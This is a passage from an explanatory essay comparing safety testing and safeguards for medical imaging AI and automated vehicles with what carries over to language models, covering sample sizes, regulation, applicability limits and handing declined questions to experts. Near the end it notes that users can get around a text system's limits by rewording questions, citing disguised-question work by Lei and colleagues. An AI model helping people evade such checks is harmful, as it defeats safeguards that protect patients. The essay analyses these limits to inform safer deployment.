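The prospective Thai study offers a careful way to test a system in new conditions. The system gave results in real time, but regional specialists also read every image as a safeguard, and the researchers compared the system's results with those of specially trained retina experts. The specialists could catch the system's mistakes while the researchers measured how often it made them. Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* argues that AI systems also need training to handle differences such as lighting, which experienced clinicians may know how to allow for. A clinic could then accept poorer images if it first tested the retrained system on them.

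Small samples can be enough to show that performance has collapsed, but not that it is good. The prostate researchers used 49 biopsies to examine the effect of a different scanner and 10 for a different laboratory. Even with no errors, 49 cases would show with 90% confidence only that the error rate is below 4.6%, and 10 cases only that it is below 21%.

The process for driving is less settled in the United States. The NTSB notes that no federal rules require developers to manage safety risks when they test automated vehicles on public roads, and that NHTSA doesn't evaluate the safety assessments developers submit voluntarily. Some states set their own conditions for testing. Frequent software updates complicate testing, because a test applies to one version. The Tesla in the Mountain View crash was running an older version than most of the fleet, after 13 failed attempts to update it over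 the air.

### What carries over poorly to language models

A QSAR model takes a short list of numbers with known meanings, whereas a language model takes text, and its activations may contain thousands of numbers. With 4,096 of them, the hospital would need at least 4,097 tested questions to compute leverage. With 10,000 questions, the usual rule of thumb would set the warning level at 1.23, which is meaningless because no question used to build the table can have a leverage above 1. The hospital could use fewer numbers, but it might then discard the ones that distinguish a child from an adult.

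Cars and cameras can also measure many of their own limits, such as speed or blur, but the dose assistant can't measure whether somebody forgot to mention kidney disease. Text systems are much easier to work around, too. A nurse in Thailand needed the patient to sit for another photograph, but anyone can reword a question in seconds. Lei and colleagues' disguised questions show how well rewording can work.

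The diagnostic systems have only a few possible outputs, so they can abstain whenever more than one diagnosis remains possible. Free-text answers rarely have so few alternatives.

The handover may be the hardest part to copy. A hospital can send declined questions to a pharmacist, but a public chatbot has no such expert for each subject it covers. Someone whose question it declines may ask another chatbot that answers everything.
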